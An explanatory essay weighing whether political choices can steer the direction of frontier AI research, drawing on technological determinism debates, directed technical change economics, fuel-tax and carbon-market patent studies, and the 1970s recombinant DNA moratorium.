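# Can Political Choice Steer the Direction of AI Capability Research?

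## What it means to steer AI research, and the claim that nobody can

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to get computers to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter, writing software or reading a medical scan. Most of the money now goes into general models, above all large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can then do many different tasks. The handful of companies that train the most capable models are usually called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of their research is capability research, which is meant to let AI systems do more or do it more cheaply. A smaller part is safety research, which is meant to make the systems behave as their makers intend and to detect when they do not.

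Whether people outside AI companies can influence what those companies build is part of an older question about whether people can choose which technologies get developed. Technological determinism is the view that physics and competition fix which technologies appear, and roughly when, whatever people choose. If that is right, voters and legislatures can debate what happens to finished AI systems but have no say in which systems get built. If it is wrong, or only partly right, political choices can affect what gets built.

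### Direction, rate and use

The direction of AI research is the choice of which problems, capabilities and methods receive researchers, money and computing power (compute). A developer changes direction when it moves its best people from tools that help an accountant to agents that do the accounts alone. The rate of research is how fast it progresses, whatever its direction. A developer that stops training its newest model for two months changes the rate, but may then resume the same plan. Use is what people do with the results. A law that forbids hospitals to let a model diagnose patients without a doctor governs use, and the research behind the model can continue as before.

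In practice, limits on the use or speed of AI development also affect its direction. A ban on some use shrinks the market for it, which gives companies less reason to do the research. A shortage of compute slows everybody down and also rewards work on methods that need less of it. The distinction still matters for judging evidence, because a government can fully control how people use a technology without influencing what researchers work on next.

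The leaders of the frontier developers set most of the direction, within the limits their investors and customers impose. Governments pay for research, buy systems and restrict the sale of chips, but no parliament votes on what next year's models should be able to do. Researchers have a lot of say for such a small group. The entrepreneur Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that money alone does not buy progress in AI, because so few people can advance the frontier. His example is a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta, which by Drago's account then had to add a reported five hundred million. Researchers in such demand can refuse to work on some things.

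### The determinist case, step by step

The strongest recent argument that nobody can steer AI is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025). The three run Mechanize, a start-up whose business is automating jobs, and their essay ends with an invitation for software engineers to work there. They gain if readers believe them, which is a reason to check each step of their argument but not to think any of the steps false.

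They begin with a choice their company, Mechanize, faced between building agents that take over entire jobs and building tools that assist the people who do them. They call this a false choice because they think agents that replace workers will be so much more useful that somebody will build them, and Mechanize can decide only whether to be early. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom despite any barriers people put in its way. Whatever anyone chooses, they write, people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and will develop them in much the same way.

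The argument that nobody can steer AI research starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the "tech tree" in strategy games, where a player has to acquire one technology before the next becomes available. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it.

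As evidence, they point out that inventors working independently often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same electrolytic method of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries needed explaining. For AI, Barnett and colleagues offer one data point. From the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, they infer that there was first enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

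Societies with no contact have also converged on similar inventions and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than ten thousand years. Like the Spanish, they had irrigated fields, rectangular street grids around a central plaza, the concept of zero, currency, a monarch, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the camera-type eye, which vertebrates and cephalopods evolved separately. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

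Barnett and colleagues also try to explain the technologies that people did hold back. They argue that restraint succeeds when another technology does much the same job at a similar cost, or when the advantage comes so slowly that nobody loses much by waiting. They put human cloning in the slow category. They argue that AI meets neither condition, because a machine can in principle do any task, the economic gain would be large and quick, and a nation that abstained would soon fall behind the others.

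Simultaneous invention is the most impressive part of this argument, but it supports less than it seems to. It shows that removing one inventor would not have prevented the invention, so the jet engine would have flown without Whittle. Whittle and von Ohain, however, both lived in countries that were rearming and wanted faster aircraft. If demand steers invention, which is the central idea of the economic theory of directed technical change, we would expect two people to answer the same demand at the same time. To show that the jet engine was coming regardless, one would have to remove the demand as well. The list is also a biased sample, because it includes only people who succeeded, and inventions that nobody pursued left no patents to count.

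### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and encryption

Barnett and colleagues base their condition about substitutes largely on the contrast between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which rely on the same underlying physics. By their account, regulation was able to nearly end nuclear power in the United States because people could heat their homes with coal, oil, natural gas and hydroelectricity instead. No conventional explosive is nearly as powerful as a nuclear bomb, and many countries built and stockpiled bombs despite international efforts against proliferation.

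The comparison is well chosen because it holds so much constant, but the weapons half is less clear-cut. The "many countries" with nuclear weapons currently number nine, and far more could have built them. South Africa built several and dismantled them, and the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak. A unique and overwhelming military advantage did not compel every state that could have had it to acquire and keep it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that American protection gave US allies a substitute of sorts, and that the non-proliferation treaty came only after five states had tested weapons. Both points are fair, and the second is more worrying for AI. A treaty that keeps a hundred countries from building something does not undo the invention if one country has already built it, and a single frontier developer is enough to create a new AI capability.

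In the encryption example, the government had far less success. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended reader can recover them, and in the 1990s the United States tried to keep the strong kind out of general circulation. Barnett and colleagues recount that the government classed it as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, a piece of hardware with a back door for the authorities. Within five years, they write, these efforts collapsed as encryption software spread over the Internet. (They overstate the prosecutions somewhat. The best-known target, Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, went through a long investigation and never faced charges.)

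Anyone with an internet connection could copy an encryption program for free. The closest thing in AI is a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and a government would probably find it just as hard to recall. But training the next frontier model takes vast numbers of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. So the encryption case is a good guide to controlling released software, but not to controlling research that needs heavy equipment.

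Barnett and colleagues also cite the Catholic monarchies that licensed and censored printers but failed to stop Protestantism, and the British ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers got round. In all the historical examples, the technology existed before anybody tried to contain it. The rulers wanted to limit who had it or what people did with it, not to get inventors to work on something else. The examples are evidence that the spread of a useful thing is hard to stop, but they have almost no bearing on the direction of research.

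Even the controls that failed took time to fail. If encryption controls held for most of five years, they lasted longer than the two years that, by Mechanize's estimate, passed between when GPT-4 could first have been built and when it was.

### Older versions of the argument

Determinists have been making this case for a long time, usually with more reservations. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) took up Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist, and said he believed the mills had to come in that order. He too cited simultaneous invention, though he granted that the idea of simultaneity was impressionistic. He added that technology makes few sudden leaps, since nobody in 1700 was trying to extract power from the atom, and that scientists can predict its general course some decades ahead.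 He explained this pattern by two constraints: people cannot apply knowledge they do not have, and they cannot build what their workshops are unable to make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but only as an expensive toy. Steam engines could not produce power economically until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy.

Yet Heilbroner also wrote that the direction of technological advance is "partially the result of social policy". His example was manufacture from interchangeable parts, which appeared first in France and then independently in England, but took hold in neither for want of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guilds. Two countries developed the method separately, as a determinist would predict, but its adoption still depended on policy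 and prices. Heilbroner concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular period, one in which technical change has broken loose and the agencies that might guide it are still rudimentary.

Heilbroner said little about what forces an unwilling society to adopt a new technology. Allan Dafoe, who worked on technological determinism as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, attributes it to rivalry. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he said that a group that gains an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the rest, who either adopt the same thing or lose their resources to the fitter group. Scholars call this military–economic adaptationism. It is a better foundation for determinism than the tech tree because it requires only competition, not a law of history. It also implies that determinism should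 be weaker where one rule binds all the rivals, or where they can check that the others are keeping an agreement, because abstaining then puts them at much less of a disadvantage. This kind of selection works on states over decades, which is compatible with a good deal of freedom inside one company in one year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives the most exact version of the claim in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasons that neglect cannot last for ever, because as instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough, or else some indirect route opens up. Bostrom does not claim that the conjecture must be true, since some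 capability might stay too difficult however long people tried, or might depend on one particular technology that nobody ever develops.

The conjecture includes no dates. It concerns capabilities, and different technologies can provide the same capability. Bostrom allowed that the choice of which research to fund could bring some capabilities sooner, and that the eventual results might depend on the order in which technologies arrive. He also noted that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Someone can therefore fully accept the conjecture and still think it very important what a government funds next year.

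David Collingridge, a British historian of science, raised a different doubt in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To control a technology, people have to know that it will do harm and still be able to change it, and he thought that both were seldom true at once. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by the writer Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*), and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. The *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that young technologies are still fluid, but their effects become apparent only after people have turned them into products, deployed them on a large scale and arranged economic life around them.

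The dilemma is awkward for anyone who wants to redirect AI research. Research comes before products, so it is the easiest stage at which to intervene, but also the stage when people know least about the consequences. Control is still possible, but it gets harder the longer people wait, and Collingridge concluded that they should favour technologies that stay easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work with present concerns about accountability and public engagement in innovation. The connection is natural because, when change is easiest, hardly anyone outside the laboratory knows there is a decision to make.

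### Replies to the Mechanize essay

Drago's essay is the most detailed reply. He calls the Mechanize position technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who will be damned. He thinks both ideas appeal to people because nobody is to blame for helping along an outcome that is already settled. Drago has a commercial interest too. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that answer to individual users, one of the alternatives he recommends.

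Drago first disputes the claim that separated societies develop the same technologies independently. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel as an example. Drago answers that the peoples of Mesoamerica knew the wheel and put it on children's toys but never built a cart. The Maya built raised limestone causeways, one of them over sixty miles long and almost perfectly straight, but had no wheeled vehicles. The Incas carried cargo on the backs of llamas. Drago also cites the geared astronomical device that Greeks built in the second century BC, which nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, which builders forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years.

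These cases refute the idea that invention and adoption follow promptly once the prerequisites exist. They are weaker evidence against the version of determinism in which rivalry forces adoption, because no neighbour with wagons threatened the Aztecs before 1519. The Spanish, who arrived that year, had wagons but also brought horses, steel and smallpox, and the Aztec state fell within two years. Frontier AI developers are not isolated in this way, and most could name a competitor that would gain if they left out a capability.

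Drago next objects that the essay narrows its thesis as it goes on. It first claims that technologies in general emerge almost of their own accord, but by the time it discusses nuclear power, the claim covers only technologies that confer a quick and overwhelming advantage. He thinks this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because any technology that people failed to develop can be ruled not decisive on the grounds that they failed to develop it. He is half right. The condition does have content, since one can judge whether a technology has a substitute without knowing whether it was developed, by comparing electricity prices or the explosive yields of bombs. But Barnett and colleagues never say how large an advantage must be, or how long restraint must last before it counts against them. They dismiss the example of cloning on the grounds that a single generation is too short a test, although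 a generation is a very long time on the timescales that AI companies talk about.

His best argument concerns energy, which Barnett and colleagues also use to illustrate substitutes. Drago writes that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Then people who worried about the climate put subsidies, capital and talent into renewable sources through their unprofitable years, until the electricity was competitively priced. Solar power became cheaper partly through a learning curve, meaning that costs fell as makers produced more. If this is right, the Mechanize condition gives much less reason for fatalism. Whether a substitute exists depends partly on earlier decisions about research, and a government that finds a harmful technology irreplaceable can pay people to work on replacing it.

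The analogy is limited because solar panels only had to become cheap. Electricity is the same to the customer whatever produced it, but a safer or more modest AI system would have to match the capabilities of a rival that improves every few months. Drago admits that the race is close to time-critical. He thinks that if too many people lose their economic influence to automation before assisting tools catch up, those tools could end up like nuclear energy, which was once feasible but became too expensive compared with the alternatives.

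He also argues that people chose to bring AI itself forward. Google published the research paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. Rich donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect much of it. He claims that these choices brought general intelligence decades closer, and he cites how sharply experts have shortened their forecasts since 2020. This is his weakest evidence, because experts may have changed their minds only because their earlier forecasts were wrong. Nobody can test how AI would have developed in the 2010s without OpenAI, and the estimate that GPT-4 appeared within two years of becoming affordable suggests that these choices sped up AI by a few years at most. That estimate is not decisive either, since the supply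 of chips depended partly on how many people were already buying them for AI.

Drago asks why Mechanize needs to recruit if the outcome is inevitable, and compares the company to Marx, who declared the revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to get it started. Barnett and colleagues have an answer, because they say openly that people can hasten automation or leave it to others. But they cannot then maintain that choices make no difference, since a company that recruits in order to bring automation forward believes that recruits affect the rate.

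Other objections start from single decisions. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Had he judged otherwise, the history of technology might have ended there or taken a different course. But his decision concerned the use of a weapon both sides already had, so it bears on the determinist argument only through Bostrom's condition that effort does not cease. Movable type is a more relevant case. Printers in China had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but Chinese needs thousands of characters and the Latin alphabet only a few dozen, so the method transformed book production in Europe rather than in China. The same invention arrived twice with very different consequences, which suggests that even perfect convergence in what people invent would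 not settle what follows.

### What eventual arrival leaves open

The essay's strong claim is that the same technologies would emerge in the same order and the same way whatever people chose. Its weak claim comes at the end of the historical part, where Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible and insist only that humanity cannot forgo a transformative technology altogether. Nearly all their evidence is for the weak claim, which leaves open when such a technology arrives, how it is developed, and which other technologies come first.

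In reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, a blog essay by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that the end point is fixed but disputes the conclusion. It compares the development of AI to the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to hold such distant territories for ever, so independence was coming in any case. Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully. India's independence came with millions of people displaced and hundreds of thousands dead, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The end point was the same, but the paths were enormously different. The writer accepts that delay can also do harm, and expects that fights against self-driving cars, for example, will lead to deaths. But going faster leaves a society less time to prepare, and whoever chooses to go faster has to defend that choice on its merits.

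The strong claim is weakest on the order in which inventions arrive. Dependence between inventions only partly determines that order. The telescope needs lenses, so lens-grinding had to come before it, but when neither of two inventions needs the other, either can come first. Drago gives the example of computer security, where attack and defence both depend on the Internet, but nothing in the technology requires the attacking tools to arrive before the defensive ones.

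This leaves room for differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous AI capability will arrive in 2030 and an adequate defence in 2033, and that each unprotected year carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk over those three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Slowing the whole field by two years moves the dates to 2032 and 2035 but leaves the risk unchanged. Redirecting funding so that the defence arrives in 2031, with the dangerous capability still due in 2030, cuts the unprotected period to one year and the risk to 5 per cent. Comparing only whether the technologies eventually arrive would miss this difference, because both exist by 2035 in all three cases.

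Protections often don't slow down when research does, although in the example they all do. Legislatures, courts and ordinary habits of caution develop at their own pace, so delaying a dangerous capability by two years gives them two more years to adapt. That is the argument for changing the rate of research as well as its direction.

Differential development is difficult for reasons that Drago mostly concedes. It takes capital, concentrated effort and a clear view of the problem ahead, which Collingridge's dilemma makes hard to get. The same work often both reduces and increases risk. A model that finds software flaws helps owners repair them and intruders exploit them, and safety research can hasten a system's deployment by making it more useful. Someone also has to be willing to fund protection before customers will pay for it.

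Competition also limits which designs companies can choose. If a safer design costs slightly more, regulation or loyal customers can keep it in use. But if the riskier design is ten times as productive, a company that a rule requires to use the safer one will probably lose to rivals the rule doesn't cover. So the disagreement is about quantities we can at least try to estimate: how much the alternatives differ in cost and performance, how many rivals a rule covers, and how quickly the gap could close if somebody funded the work. General arguments about whether technology can be steered don't settle these questions, though actual attempts at steering it sometimes do.

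The first question about any such attempt is what it redirected. It may have moved researchers, money or compute from one problem to another, or it may have changed only how fast the work went or who was allowed to use the result. The means matter too, since a tax, a grant, a ban, a purchase order and a staff revolt act on different people and at different stages of the work. The hardest thing to know is what would have happened without the policy, because a company that announces a change under pressure may have been planning it anyway, and there is seldom anything to compare a single company with. It also matters how long the shift lasted. Barnett and colleagues predict that barriers delay and then give way, so a shift that lasted one year supports them, while one that outlived the policy behind it counts against them. Their prediction also depends on whether a substitute was available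 when the pressure came, and if there was one, we need to know whether it had always been there or somebody had paid to develop it.

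## Fuel prices and the invention of cleaner cars

Economists have measured how prices and policy affect the direction of invention more carefully in energy than in almost any other field. Patent offices keep dated records of who invented what, governments tax fuel at very different rates, and an engineer can usually tell whether an invention helps a car burn petrol or do without it. The electric car is also relevant to the Mechanize argument that restraint needs a ready substitute, because it is a substitute that somebody had to develop.

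The British economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when something becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) cites air conditioners as an example. Innovation made them cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose.

### Price, market size and accumulated knowledge

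Daron Acemoglu developed this idea into a general theory in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Inventors pursue profit, and two effects can pull them in opposite directions. The price effect encourages them to improve equipment for making scarce, expensive goods, because that equipment earns more. The market size effect encourages them to improve equipment for making goods produced in bulk, because more producers will buy it. Which effect is stronger depends on how readily buyers switch from one good to the other.

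The 2012 model applies this to pollution. An economy produces its output from a clean input and a dirty one, such as electricity from wind and from coal, and each input requires workers and machines. At the start of each period every scientist chooses a sector. If her project succeeds, she improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage and holds a patent on it for one period. The profit she can expect from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

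Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

where c stands for clean and d for dirty. The first ratio, η, compares the chances that a project succeeds. The second is the price effect, with p the price of each input. The exponent depends on α, the share of income that goes to machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third in their numerical example. The exponent is then 1.5, so a 10 per cent rise in the relative price of clean energy makes clean research about 15 per cent more profitable, other things equal. L is the number of workers in each sector and so the size of the market for new machines. A is the average quality of the machines that earlier inventors left behind. If clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, this last term halves the profit from improving them, because a given percentage improvement adds less to a worse machine.

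Better machines make an input cheaper, which weakens the price effect but also attracts customers and workers. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how strongly buyers shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. If the chances of success are equal, the profit ratio after prices and workers have adjusted is roughly the quality ratio Ac/Ad raised to the power (1−α)(ε−1).

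Suppose again that clean machines are half as good. With an elasticity of 3, clean research earns about 40 per cent of what dirty research earns. With an elasticity of 10, it earns less than 2 per cent, because nearly everyone buys the better product. With an elasticity of 0.5, the inputs are complements, meaning that producers need both, and clean research earns about 26 per cent more than dirty research because the weaker input limits output. So when two technologies are substitutes, research goes to the one that is already ahead and widens its lead, which economists call path dependence.

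### When a temporary policy has a lasting effect

Path dependence can also help a government that wants to change the direction of research. With an elasticity of 3, a subsidy of about 150 per cent on the profits from clean inventions would move scientists to clean research. While the subsidy lasts, clean machines improve and dirty ones do not. Once clean machines have caught up, scientists earn as much by staying in clean research, and the government can end the subsidy. A temporary subsidy can still last decades. If clean technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the long-run rate in the numerical example, it takes 35 years to go from half as good as dirty technology to equally good. If the government first waits ten years while dirty technology improves at the same rate, catching up takes 45 years from the start of the subsidy.

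With weaker substitutes, the switch to clean research still lasts, but it no longer solves the pollution problem. When α is one third, a lasting switch stops dirty production from growing in the long run only if the elasticity is above 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, scientists remain in the clean sector after the subsidy ends, but their inventions make the economy richer, which also raises demand for the dirty input. At an elasticity of 1.25, dirty production would keep growing by about a third of a per cent a year, so the government would have to regulate production permanently. The switch itself fails to last only when the two inputs are complements, because scientists then return to whichever sector is behind.

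Acemoglu and colleagues also consider inventions, such as chimney filters, that reduce pollution from existing machines instead of replacing them. A subsidy can draw scientists to this work too, but the government has to keep paying it forever because filters never become a rival product that can win customers from the dirty machine. Long-run growth is also slower because fewer scientists are raising productivity.

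They recommend taxing dirty production to reduce present pollution and subsidizing clean research to influence future technology. A tax alone can do both, but only at a much higher rate. In one of their simulations, with an elasticity of 10, the carbon tax had to start 40 times higher without the research subsidy than with it.

### Energy prices, fuel taxes and patents

The theory assumes that researchers respond to prices but does not specify how strongly. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, measured the response using American patents from 1970 to 1994. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors. Higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions, and so did better existing knowledge. He found that leaving out the quality of knowledge distorted the results, which makes sense because inventors cannot respond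 to a price without earlier work to build on.

Higher energy prices had a modest effect on invention. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) reports that Popp's estimates imply that an energy price rise of nearly 10 per cent in the late 1970s eventually increased the share of patents for energy-saving technology by 3.14 per cent. This is a proportional change, so a share of 10 per cent would become about 10.3 per cent. The cause is also hard to isolate using national totals, because other changes in the American economy during the oil shocks may have affected both energy prices and invention.

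*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) got round this problem by comparing car-industry firms with one another. It counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which removed many trivial ones. It classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents on the internal combustion engine as dirty. The 2012 working paper of the same title counted about 6,500 clean inventions and 18,500 dirty ones since 1978.

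Car makers sell disproportionately in their home markets, so a change in Japanese fuel tax matters more to Toyota than to General Motors. Aghion and colleagues could therefore calculate a separate fuel price for each firm and test whether the firms facing larger increases changed their research more. A worldwide boom in battery science would affect all the firms and would not by itself produce that pattern.

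Firms that faced higher fuel prices filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones, and the result held when only the tax part of the price was used. Firms that already had many patents of one kind, clean or dirty, went on to file more of that kind. Firms also invented more clean technology if their inventors worked in countries where other firms were already doing so.

Firms need not specialise in this way. A company with excellent petrol engines sells more cars, so it earns more from each further improvement, but it also has less left to improve. The working paper roughly checks which effect should be larger, using an American car that cost $26,850 and would burn about $17,000 of petrol in ten years. On those figures, the sales effect is larger even if the elasticity of substitution between car models is only 3, and earlier research had put it between 5 and 37.

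Aghion and colleagues estimated an equation that multiplies the fuel price, raised to some power, by a term for the accumulated knowledge of the firm and its neighbours. If the power is 1 for clean patents and −0.5 for dirty ones (values chosen for easy arithmetic, not their estimates), a 10 per cent rise in the fuel price increases clean patents by 10 per cent and reduces dirty ones by nearly 5 per cent. A firm that would have filed 50 of each now files 55 clean and about 48 dirty. A firm with a long history in petrol engines, which would have filed 5 clean and 95 dirty, now files 5.5 clean and about 91 dirty. The percentage changes are the same for both firms, but the first gains ten times as many clean patents.

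With these powers, the fuel price would have to rise about sevenfold for the petrol specialist to file as many clean patents as dirty ones, if its knowledge stayed fixed. But each year's extra clean patents would add to that knowledge and make further clean patents more likely the next year, so most of the effect of a lasting tax would build up slowly through this accumulation.

None of this directly tests whether the new direction outlasts the policy, because fuel taxes rarely disappear. The closest thing to a test is the oil price collapse of 1986. Calel and Dechezleprêtre report that the share of low-carbon patents in Europe surged in the early 1980s and then stayed roughly level until the mid-1990s. That is consistent with path dependence, but it is a single series with nothing to compare it with.

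### The European carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, allows a cleaner comparison between firms with and without a policy. It requires more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants to hold a tradable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To limit paperwork, it covers only plants above a certain size, so two similar companies can face different rules because one has a slightly larger furnace.

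Calel and Dechezleprêtre used this threshold to match 3,428 regulated firms with 4,373 unregulated ones in the same countries and industries, with similar sales, ages and patent records. They compared how much each group's patenting changed between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009. The regulated firms filed 316 low-carbon patents in the second period. Calel and Dechezleprêtre estimated from this comparison that the firms would have filed 232 without the carbon market, so the increase was 36.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 to 69 per cent. The firms' patents on other technologies rose by 1.9 per cent, so the low-carbon research did not displace other research.

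The effect on European research as a whole was much smaller. Extended to all 5,568 regulated firms in the data, the estimate comes to 183 extra patents, an increase of 9.1 per cent for those firms but less than 1 per cent for the European Patent Office. Low-carbon patenting took off in 2005, but the carbon market explains only about 2 per cent of that surge, so judging the policy by the total alone would give it far too much credit. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also found no convincing sign that 12,000 likely suppliers and customers of the regulated firms had changed their research.

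The 9.1 per cent figure is less certain than the 36.2 per cent figure. Regulated firms filed 2,189 low-carbon patents in the second period, and the matched firms filed only about one in seven of them. Most of the largest inventors had no comparable unregulated firm to be matched with, so the estimate for them assumes that the policy added about two patents per firm, however many the firm normally filed. If large inventors responded in proportion to their size, the true effect was larger than 9.1 per cent.

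Still, the price was too low to expect more than a small effect. Permits averaged around 10 euros a tonne between 2005 and 2009 and were close to zero for much of that time. Power producers could also comply without any research, by running their gas plants before their coal plants. The American programme against acid rain had similarly met its targets largely through low-sulphur coal and existing filters, known as scrubbers, and patenting of sulphur controls fell steeply after trading began in 1995. A policy can achieve its goal and still leave the direction of research almost unchanged if firms can comply with technology they already have.

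### Emission standards, public attitudes and shale gas

More recent work has changed the evidence on which policies matter. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025) studied car patents from 2000 to 2016 and separated fuel taxes from emission standards, which limit the average carbon dioxide per kilometre of the cars a company sells. Earlier studies had found that standards did not increase green patenting. Rozendaal and Vollebergh think those studies used the wrong measure, since many standards were looser than what the average firm already achieved. Their own measure is how much a typical carmaker had to improve each year to meet the next announced target.

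Measured that way, standards strongly increased patents on electric and hydrogen cars, and did so more reliably than fuel taxes. Neither policy reduced dirty patenting, although higher fuel prices before tax did. This qualifies the earlier finding by Aghion and colleagues that higher fuel prices, including tax, moved firms away from petrol engines. Perhaps the policies mainly added clean research on top of the old kind, as the carbon market seems to have done. The lack of a reduction is discouraging for anyone who wants less of some kind of research, not just more of an alternative.

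Customers can also encourage green innovation without any new law. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, estimate that realistic increases in public concern about the environment, combined with more competition between firms, can increase green innovation as much as a major rise in fuel prices. Competition matters because a company with rivals has more to lose when its customers start to care.

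All these studies measure invention by counting patents, which misses inventions that can't be patented or that firms keep secret. A patent on a slightly better door seal for an electric car also counts as much as one on a new battery, unless researchers weight patents by citations or by the number of countries where the firm filed. Still, patent counts tend to move with research spending, and comparisons within one industry avoid the worst distortions. The counts are better evidence of the direction of research than of how much it achieved.

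Prices can also pull research away from clean technology. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let dirty production depend on a fuel that gradually runs out. As extraction becomes more expensive, scientists turn to clean technology without any policy. The American shale boom had the opposite effect. From the late 2000s, new drilling methods made natural gas much cheaper, and power companies burned it in place of coal. That cut emissions at first, because gas is cleaner than coal, but it also made wind and solar power harder to sell, which reduced the reward for improving them.

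Patenting in renewable energy fell in the early 2010s after years of growth. Cheaper gas was probably not the only reason, because solar makers were in a ruinous price war and several European governments were cutting subsidies. But the theory predicts a fall when gas gets cheaper, even if nobody intends it. The review chapter *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022) reports ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices, and there is no reason why it should respond only to price increases.

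### Which conditions could hold for AI

Two of the theory's conditions plausibly hold for AI. Developers pursue paying customers, so a policy that enlarged the market for one kind of system should attract research to it. Knowledge also accumulates along particular lines, as companies build up software, training data and expertise for one method and chip makers design hardware to suit it. That would give AI research some of the path dependence of the car industry and make early intervention cheaper than late intervention.

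But the energy model assumes that progress on coal does little for wind. In AI, the same AI model can power both a tool that assists an accountant and an agent that replaces her, so an advance in one often benefits the other. Such spillovers would keep the neglected line of research from falling far behind, which would make it easier to redirect companies but also easier for them to go back once the policy ended.

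The most important unknown is the elasticity of substitution between each pair of technologies. We would need to know it to judge, for example, whether a tax on AI that replaces workers could shift research permanently or only while the tax was in force. If customers see two kinds of system as near-equivalents, the inferior one attracts almost no research until it catches up, but once ahead it keeps its lead without help.

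High substitutability would also make it less necessary for every country to act. In a two-country version of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulating only the richer region may prevent disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. It is hard to say whether AI would behave the same way. Car makers had years of notice before an emission standard took effect, and the gap between regulated and unregulated firms in the carbon market became visible only around 2008, three years after the market opened, whereas frontier AI developers replace their models several times in three years.

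Much safety research resembles the filter on the chimney. A monitor that watches an AI agent for misbehaviour makes the agent less dangerous but does not compete with it. If the theory carries over to AI, a temporary subsidy for this kind of work would have no lasting effect, and somebody would have to keep paying for it or requiring it. A new design that was safer and worked as well could eventually survive without that support.

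## Research bans and moratoriums in biology

Fuel taxes and emission standards changed which car research was profitable, but car makers could still work on whatever they liked. Biologists and the governments that fund them have gone further and stopped a line of research several times, in some cases before there was a product to sell. Their decisions are the closest precedents for choosing not to build some kind of AI.

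### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have combined from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University made some using DNA from a tumour virus and planned to put it into living gut bacteria. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts that another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and that Berg, though annoyed, consulted colleagues and shelved the experiment. A year later new methods made such work far easier. Scientists at a research conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and in July 1974 the academy's committee, chaired by Berg, called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments.

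Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, and some scientists thought it unnecessary. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the call for it but soon changed his mind. Grace found that every laboratory complied nonetheless. The moratorium covered only three types of experiment, partly because the scientists who proposed it thought a short list was more likely to be accepted. It lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists and physicians met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, graded experiments by risk. They kept the most dangerous ones banned and allowed others with suitable precautions.

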